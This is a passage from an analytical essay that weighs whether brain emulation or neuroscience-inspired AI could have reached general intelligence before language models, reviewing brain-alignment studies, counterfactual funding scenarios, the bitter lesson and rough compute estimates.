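In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Zador and 26 co-authors, including LeCun, Bengio, Jeff Hawkins and Doris Tsao, argued for a new effort to draw on neuroscience in AI. They agreed with the sceptics that AI's recent borrowings from neuroscience often relied on decades-old findings, but saw this as a missed opportunity. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave just like a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam.

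They argued that perception and movement took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, while abstract thought took very little time. Most of the work of building general AI would therefore be matching animals, and the last step to human intelligence would be much smaller. Language models have since reversed that order by proving theorems before any robot can live like a beaver. The argument may still be right about robots, but it was a poor guide to which abilities would come first.

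Their point about energy has held up better. They put the energy used to train GPT-3 at over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours in 32 years, roughly 180 times less. This shows that a more efficient method exists, but not that neuroscientists are close to finding it. At a 2024 National Academies workshop, Ankit Patel, who works in both neuroscience and engineering, said that building powerful AI no longer required insights from neuroscience experiments.

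### Do language models resemble the brain anyway?

Engineers might have arrived at the brain's solution without trying to copy it. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested this on 43 models. They gave the models the same sentences that people had read or heard while researchers recorded their brain activity. For each small region or electrode, they fitted a weighted sum of the model's internal activity to part of the recordings and then predicted the rest. The score was

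correlation between prediction and recording ÷ highest correlation the noisy data allowed

GPT2-xl, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, scored close to 100% on two sets of brain recordings and 32% on a third. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher (r = 0.44), but performance on other language tasks made no difference. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is probably optimised for prediction too.

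A score of 100% corresponds to at most about a tenth of the variation in the recordings, because the highest possible correlations were only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. GPT2-xl with random, untrained weights averaged about 51%, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as a sign that the transformer's design might itself be brain-like.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain*, found a much more mundane explanation in the same recordings. The usual method had put sentences from the same passage into both the fitting and the test data. Brain signals change slowly, so the response to one sentence helps predict the responses to its neighbours. On data split this way, a model given only which sentences were close together in time, and no information about language, predicted the recordings better than GPT2-xl.

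When they kept whole passages apart, GPT2-xl explained 3 to 4% of the variation in the most reliable set of recordings. The table shows how much of GPT2-xl's success in that set's two experiments could be explained by simpler information.

| Information used | Untrained GPT2-xl | Trained GPT2-xl |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 98% and 100% | 39% and 61% |
| Also fixed word meanings | – | 81% and 90% |
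| Also word senses and grammar | – | 90% and 98% |

On the third set of recordings, where GPT2-xl had scored 32%, it now did no better than chance. This largely refutes the argument from untrained models. The trained model did capture some information about language, mostly the meanings of individual words. Feghhi and colleagues didn't test data sets with many hours of recordings per person, where a better model might have more of an advantage.

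Later work is mixed. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, compared language models with brain scans of 304 people and got a better fit by adding predictions that reached further ahead. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that the fit improves with model size. But Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, found that the internal activity most useful for predicting the next word wasn't the best match for the brain. They think language models fit because they pick up many features of language, whatever the brain's goal may be. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found a good fit in Mandarin, English and French, but prediction didn't explain how the fit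 varied across a model's layers.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains* (Jia, 2026) reports the harshest test so far. It required models to beat controls, such as the same model activity shifted in time, and to reproduce the patterns found when comparing one brain recording with another. None of 146 combined comparisons passed. In one data set, recordings from real brains passed the pattern test easily, so passing was possible there. In another, the brain recordings also failed, so the models' failure there is much less informative. Jia doesn't present the result as a verdict on all language models.

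Nobody used brain recordings to design GPT-2, so even a perfect match between the two wouldn't show that neuroscience led to language models. It would show that engineering and evolution had separately produced similar solutions. That would be a reason to expect less from copying the brain, since engineers had reached those solutions without copying it.

### Ancestry or design

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes AI systems as an evolutionary tree, with neural networks near the root and chatbots on a recent branch. On this tree, GPT-6 Astra and Numenta's HTM are distant cousins that both descend from the artificial neuron. Language models are on the branch that uses backpropagation, while Numenta based HTM's learning rule on the cortex.

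If "neuroscience-inspired" describes any system descended from a model based on the brain, it includes language models, and the brain-inspired route won. But it also includes image generators, spam filters and almost everything else in deep learning, and nobody in 2015 would have needed to choose between that route and language models. If the term describes only systems designed to follow a theory of how brains compute, language models don't qualify, and the route hasn't yet produced general intelligence.

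The choice of meaning also affects what more money for neuroscience could have done. Language models depended on a few ideas about neurons and learning that were published by 1958, and perhaps on Hubel and Wiesel's work, which eventually gave deep learning a boost. More funding in 1990 or 2015 couldn't have sped up those discoveries. It could have helped a rival design only by producing something new and specific enough to use, and DeepMind's experience suggests that in 2017 even a rich laboratory with many neuroscientists had no such finding. But DeepMind never spent a decade on a single theory of the cortex, so its record is weaker evidence about whether the cortex uses a powerful algorithm that nobody has found.

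## Arguments about alternative histories

Nobody can rerun the years since 2008 with a bigger budget or a luckier discovery, but we can change one thing on paper and work out what would have followed. Four changes are worth trying:

- a crash programme to emulate the brain from 2008
- language models' computing power for the groups with theories of the cortex
- an early discovery of how the cortex learns
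- a ten-year delay to language models

A brain-derived system counts as arriving first if it reaches general intelligence by about 2025. Of the alternative histories, probably only the one with an early discovery would have produced such a system in time, and no funder could have produced that discovery on demand.

Blaming emulation's slow progress on a shortage of money implies that more money would have sped it up, which is a claim about an alternative history. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) similarly describes counterfactual history as a method for finding the causes at work in a particular episode.

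The method is better at showing that a change would not have been enough than at showing that it would. If a project needed five things and one didn't exist until 2025, funding the other four wouldn't have been enough to finish it in 2020. To show that the project would have succeeded, we would have to know that every step works, including steps nobody has tried.

Knowing which approach won also distorts our judgment of the brain-derived routes, whose failure doesn't prove that they had to fail. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), a paper about a language model, suggests that if mainframes had beaten minicomputers, people might now call small independent machines an inevitable dead end. It adds that early computing might have gone very differently if John von Neumann hadn't met Herman Goldstine on a railway platform in 1944 and heard about ENIAC, an early electronic computer.

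### A crash emulation programme from 2008

Suppose a government reads Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap in 2008 and commits $500 million a year to emulation, over seven times the Human Brain Project's average annual income. Its managers are competent and spend nothing on side projects.

By about 2014 the programme has an atlas of the worm's signals, which in reality appeared in 2023. It images a fly's brain by 2013 and hires 250 people, who take three years to trace the neurons by hand. Models of the fly's feeding circuit follow in 2017, seven years earlier than in reality.

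A mouse brain is much harder to map. Microscopes with 61 beams become available in 2015. If their speed depends on the number of beams, 30 of them could image a mouse brain in about four years, so the images are ready around 2020. Proofreading costs $7–21 billion by the Wellcome Trust's estimate, which assumed the software of 2023, but the programme's entire income up to 2025 is $8.5 billion. The programme therefore can't complete most of the mouse map until better tracing software, a product of deep learning, arrives in 2025.

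A budget ten times larger would pay for the proofreading, but it would not give the programme a way to record every neuron in a living mouse or bring it anywhere near mapping a human brain.

Working from the field's current state, Schons gives an optimistic forecast of a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, if researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. He adds that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50. The crash programme would have started in 2008, only 17 years before 2025, but would have had to beat his optimistic human date by more than 20 years. Sandberg's model, which put the chance of emulation before 2040 at 2.4%, also suggests that such early success was unlikely.

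### What the programme might have found on the way

Thousands of people studying how brains work might have discovered something useful for AI long before they finished an emulation. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) thought that emulation research would first produce a crude and distorted human-like mind, and that even before then it would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", his name for neuroscience-inspired AI. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, he considered it fairly likely that AI would arrive first even if emulation advanced quickly, because engineers could build AI from partial emulations.

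The argument depends on what each route needs. An emulation needs everything that affects how a particular brain behaves, including its wiring, the rules for each type of cell, its slow chemistry and its ways of learning. General intelligence probably needs only some of this. Suppose emulation requires n discoveries, AI requires k of the same n, and researchers make them in random order. The AI is then possible before the emulation unless the very last discovery is one of the k, so

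P(AI possible first) = 1 − k/n

In this model, if emulation requires ten discoveries and AI requires only three of them, there is a 70% chance that AI becomes possible first. In the other 30% of cases, both become possible at the same moment. Emulation never comes first, because anyone who can build an emulation already has everything the AI needs.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) thinks emulation will probably require tiny probes that can monitor large numbers of synapses in a living brain, because much of the brain's processing takes place inside its cells. Neuroscience-inspired AI could probably do without these probes, because engineers who don't know how the brain performs some step can write a different algorithm that does the same job.

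Eth doesn't think the order is fixed. The two routes share so much technology that he expects them to succeed fairly close together, so emulation could come first if the probes arrive early. He also warns that dividing AI into three types is a simplification and that his conclusions are open to revision.

Some supporters of emulation also expect their work to help AI. Schons sees emulations as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions so that engineers can use them elsewhere. Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who coined the term "whole brain emulation", discussed ways to achieve it on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth*, 2021). In a forum post that year about an interview with Koene, Steven Byrnes interpreted Koene as believing that researchers will understand the brain's algorithms before they can emulate a brain.

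Byrnes explained the reasoning with a computer program that factorises large numbers. Anyone can run it without knowing how it works, because engineers know exactly how a processor carries out each instruction. Nobody knows the parts of a brain that well, and some parts do things that no one would think to measure without first knowing what the circuit is for. Byrnes agrees with Koene's conclusion, but mainly because he thinks emulation is much harder. In 2021 he guessed emulation was about 100 years away, but didn't rule out AI based on the brain's algorithms within 20 or 30.

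Hanson takes the opposite view. He argues that if researchers can copy each type of cell without understanding the circuits, they needn't learn anything that would help an AI engineer. The scenario in his book *The Age of Em* requires emulation to arrive well before other kinds of general AI. Eth points out that the cost of an emulation must fall below human wages, and the economy must then stabilize, before anyone builds another kind of general AI. The emulations might be trying to build one during that time.

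A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, gives an analogy that helps Hanson's case. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked building nearby, people could improve their lock-picking tools for years without gaining any nanotechnology, and then get all of it at once. Emulation might similarly produce nothing useful for AI until it was almost complete.

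So far, work on emulation has contributed very little to AI. The worm and fly maps haven't revealed a general learning method, and neither has MICrONS, a project meant to find one. This is consistent with the lock-picking analogy, but also with the possibility that the field has made only the easier discoveries.

The model of the fly's visual system gives Bostrom's side some support, because its builders found the synapse strengths by training it on a task. A crash programme under pressure to show results would probably have done the same with a mouse. The more gaps it filled by training, the more its emulation would have become an ordinary AI system with some brain-like parts. The ordering argument is therefore a good reason to think emulation was the least likely route to reach general intelligence first, but it doesn't show that neuroscience-inspired AI would have beaten language models.

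### Language models' computing for theories of the cortex

Before 2018 this change would have been tiny, because Vicarious, the best-funded group basing its AI on the cortex, could easily have rented as many chips as OpenAI used for its first GPT. In 2020 it could probably also have afforded the chips for GPT-3. Much of this alternative history therefore happened for Vicarious.

Numenta is a better case, because it was small. Suppose that in 2015 a donor promises it as much computing power as the leading language model will use each year, along with engineers to run it. By 2020 that means 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At its maximum published size, HTM has about a billion synapses. Checking all of them for each of the 300 billion pieces of text that GPT-3 read would take

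10^9 × 3 × 10^11 = 3 × 10^20 operations

This is a thousandth of what the donor is offering. To use the rest, Numenta would have to make HTM about a thousand times larger.

Nobody has measured HTM's scaling exponent, which determines whether a larger HTM would be any better. Suppose Numenta started with the billion-word test, at 10^18 operations, and scaled HTM up to the amount of computing used to train GPT-3. HTM's error would drop by almost half with an exponent of 0.05, the value OpenAI measured for its own models, but by only 12% with an exponent of 0.01.

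Now suppose that the exponent is the same but that HTM's error is 30% higher for any given amount of computing. I have borrowed the 30% from the test on taxi passengers, so it is only an illustration. To catch up, HTM would need

1.3^(1/0.05) = 1.3^20 ≈ 190 times as much computing

The computing used to train the largest GPT model grew about 67-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At that rate, HTM would be three to four years behind, reaching GPT-4's level in about 2026 or 2027. A design that scales just as well can therefore still reach the same level later because it is less efficient.

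This change also becomes less plausible each year. A donor who spent hundreds of millions of dollars on HTM after 2020, without a scaling curve like OpenAI's, would have acted very differently from any real funder. A Numenta with good engineers and plenty of chips would more probably have compared HTM with deep learning, seen that deep learning improved faster, and switched to it.

### Does the bitter lesson count against the brain?

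According to a well-known argument, systems built on insight into the mind were always likely to lose. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, claimed that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research had been general ones that exploit computing power. Sutton, who helped develop reinforcement learning, gave four main examples:

- In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.
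- In Go, search and learning through self-play succeeded about 20 years later, after enormous efforts to write in human knowledge.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract.
- In computer vision, deep networks replaced programs designed to look for edges and simple shapes.

In each case, Sutton argued, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning. He attributed this to the falling cost of computing, which soon brings larger gains than any knowledge researchers can write in by hand.

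Sutton's argument is a serious criticism of several brain-derived systems. He advised against building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries. Monty has built-in geometry and AXIOM has built-in objects, and their quick learning is the short-term benefit he described.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton recommended building in "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity for themselves, and he wanted AI agents "that can discover like we can". If the cortex has a general learning algorithm, it is this kind of method, and copying it would not mean writing down what people know about the world. Backpropagation and the transformer also came from human insight, but the bitter lesson doesn't count against them, because they make good use of more computing.

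Sutton's main objection therefore doesn't apply to HTM's learning rule or predictive coding, but both still have to improve with scale. Nobody has shown that HTM does, and predictive coding has mostly fallen behind backpropagation as networks get deeper.

The lesson applies differently to emulation. An emulation would contain a lifetime of knowledge, but researchers would have copied that knowledge rather than written it by hand. More computing power would make the emulation think faster or let its owners run more copies, but it wouldn't improve the design. That suggests other methods would eventually overtake emulation, but it doesn't rule out emulation coming first.

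Sutton's evidence is also weaker than his confidence suggests. He chose his examples after the results were known, and two of them are board games whose exact rules let a computer practise without limit. He himself noted that modern vision networks still build in convolution, an idea engineers took from the visual cortex. At least one design from the brain therefore remained in use, because it worked well with more data and computing power.

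### An early discovery of the cortex's algorithm

Byrnes thinks that such a meta-method exists and that nobody has found it yet. He argues that the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units that start out with largely random connections. The algorithm can't be too complicated, because the genome has to specify it. It must also be very general, because humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change in brain design. Byrnes calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and believes that language models lack it.

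The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes for the whole body. Listing 10^14 synapses at 100 bits each would take over a million times as much space, so most of the brain's wiring must come from general rules and learning. But 750 megabytes is also enough for almost 20 million lines of computer code, so the genome's size doesn't show that the rules are simple enough for a small team to discover.

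In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes explains how the brain's algorithm could be simple even though its cells are complicated. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit of just 37 logic gates. It worked, but partly through odd physical effects, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Evolution may have used neurons in equally strange ways. Byrnes could produce a rhythm with one line of Python, but biologists have spent decades studying a group of about 30 neurons in crustaceans and still can't fully explain how it produces its rhythm.

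Byrnes therefore expects engineers to need only each circuit's useful function. He thinks the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than everything a tiny worm's nervous system does, because we know which abilities we are trying to explain. Many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. Byrnes suspects they mean working out how the brain carries out every calculation, which he agrees could take that long.

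If he is right, a small group could also afford to run the algorithm. He guesses that training a system to human level would take about a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022, and that the system could run on something like one gaming graphics card. He thinks that once the approach was doing anything impressive, superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of further work.

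One of critics' three main replies is that neuroscientists have been looking for decades without success. Byrnes answers that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, and gives wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as examples, though he concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still open when he wrote, more than 160 years after Riemann proposed it. That example supports his point, but it gives little reason to expect a discovery by 2015.

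Another reply is that machine learning has already found most of what the cortex does. Beren Millidge, one of the researchers who extended predictive coding to nearly any network, has written that machine learning has basically worked out many of the cortex's secrets. Several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well, which could mean that scale matters more than the details of the algorithm, or that all these architectures share a limitation that the cortex lacks.

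Byrnes's main evidence that language models differ from people is that the models learn largely by imitation, whereas deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language without a full language to copy. However, artificial agents trained together from scratch have also invented simple signals with consistent meanings. Language models have also improved rapidly since Byrnes made the argument in 2025, which makes it less convincing.

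The third reply is that such a powerful method would have shown early signs. The first version would probably be inefficient, needing perhaps a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and people would combine it with existing methods. Evolution works by small improvements, so parts of the brain's algorithm should be useful on their own. Byrnes replies that partial versions may do nothing that language models can't already do better, so nobody would notice the work until it was nearly finished.

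That answer is much weaker for the past. In 2008 there were no language models to compete with, and computers were still bad at recognising ordinary objects. Even a poor copy of the cortex's algorithm could have won competitions. The lack of such results before 2012 suggests that nobody was close.

Suppose, all the same, that somebody discovers the algorithm in 2005. Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21. Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power gives 10^24 for a childhood of 32 years. Assuming that programs run at a third of the hardware's rated speed, one training run would take this long:

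| Hardware | Byrnes's guess, 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | Carlsmith's central estimate, 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| World's fastest supercomputer in 2005 | 10 months | 340 years |
| 500 graphics cards in 2010, about $250,000 | 4 months | 120 years |
| 4,000 V100 chips in 2018, about $40 million | 5 hours | 3 months |

From 2005 to 2010, small versions of the system win competitions in vision and speech, and investors become interested. If Byrnes's figure is right, the group runs its first full-length training in 2010 and could reach general intelligence by about 2015. If Carlsmith's is right, that training has to wait until about 2018, and repeated attempts might delay general intelligence until 2020 or 2021, which is still before GPT-4.

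Researchers could have discovered the cortex's algorithm somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went to scaling. If the cortex's algorithm had taken as long to scale, somebody would have had to find it by about 2020.

How likely was a discovery in time? Suppose an optimist like Byrnes gives it an even chance within 25 years, and a more typical neuroscientist gives it an even chance within 200. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of a discovery between 2005 and 2018 is

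1 − 0.5^(13/25) ≈ 30% for the optimist, and 1 − 0.5^(13/200) ≈ 4% for the other

Both figures depend on the algorithm existing and on machine learning not having already found most of it. They are also on the high side, because researchers knew less about the brain in 2005. A few per cent seems a reasonable overall guess. That makes the discovery a real possibility, since it might have taken only an idea and an ordinary computer, but nobody could have secured it by doubling a budget.

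### Language models ten years late

Delaying language models would give other approaches more time to reach general intelligence first, but it would not speed up their development. A brain-derived system would therefore have arrived by 2025 only if it was already on course to do so. It is more useful to ask whether one would have arrived by about 2033, ten years after GPT-4.

Without the transformer, something like GPT-3 might have come a few years later and cost more, but the delay wouldn't have been ten years. Engineers already had attention in 2014 and large recurrent language models in 2016, and *Single Headed Attention RNN* combined the two in 2019. Recurrent models of that period gained less from extra computing than transformers did, but later recurrent designs largely closed the gap.

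A long delay to language models is easier to imagine if developers couldn't use the enormous amount of text on the internet. Suppose courts in all the major countries rule in 2016 that nobody may train an AI system on text without the owner's permission, and it takes ten years to agree on licences. Google still publishes the transformer in 2017, but uses it mainly for translation. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-3 in 2020 or ChatGPT in 2022.

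Brain mapping continues, because the ruling doesn't affect software that traces neurons. Biologists finish mapping the female fly's brain in about 2024 and the male's nervous system in 2026. But without the boom in language models, investors put less money into AI chips, and neuroscientists have no language models to write their code. If Schons's optimistic dates still hold, researchers may have a map of the mouse brain by 2033 and perhaps an early emulation, but a human emulation is at least 15 years away.

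Neuroscience-inspired AI benefits more from the delay, because a small group could use the extra time to find the right idea. Under the same assumptions as before, ten more years add a chance of about 24% by the optimist's estimate and 3% by the typical neuroscientist's. Even so, another kind of deep learning is the most likely to reach general intelligence first. Researchers in 2016 were already training networks on images, speech and games, and the ruling wouldn't have stopped them from using video or robots. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yann LeCun thinks the first general AI may come from deep learning but not from language models. In this history, he would have had much more money and many more colleagues to pursue that approach.

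Emulation would have a real chance of coming first only if the delay lasted about 25 years and covered all general-purpose deep learning, not only language models. The courts would have to find a way to allow the networks that trace neurons while banning those that might reach general intelligence.
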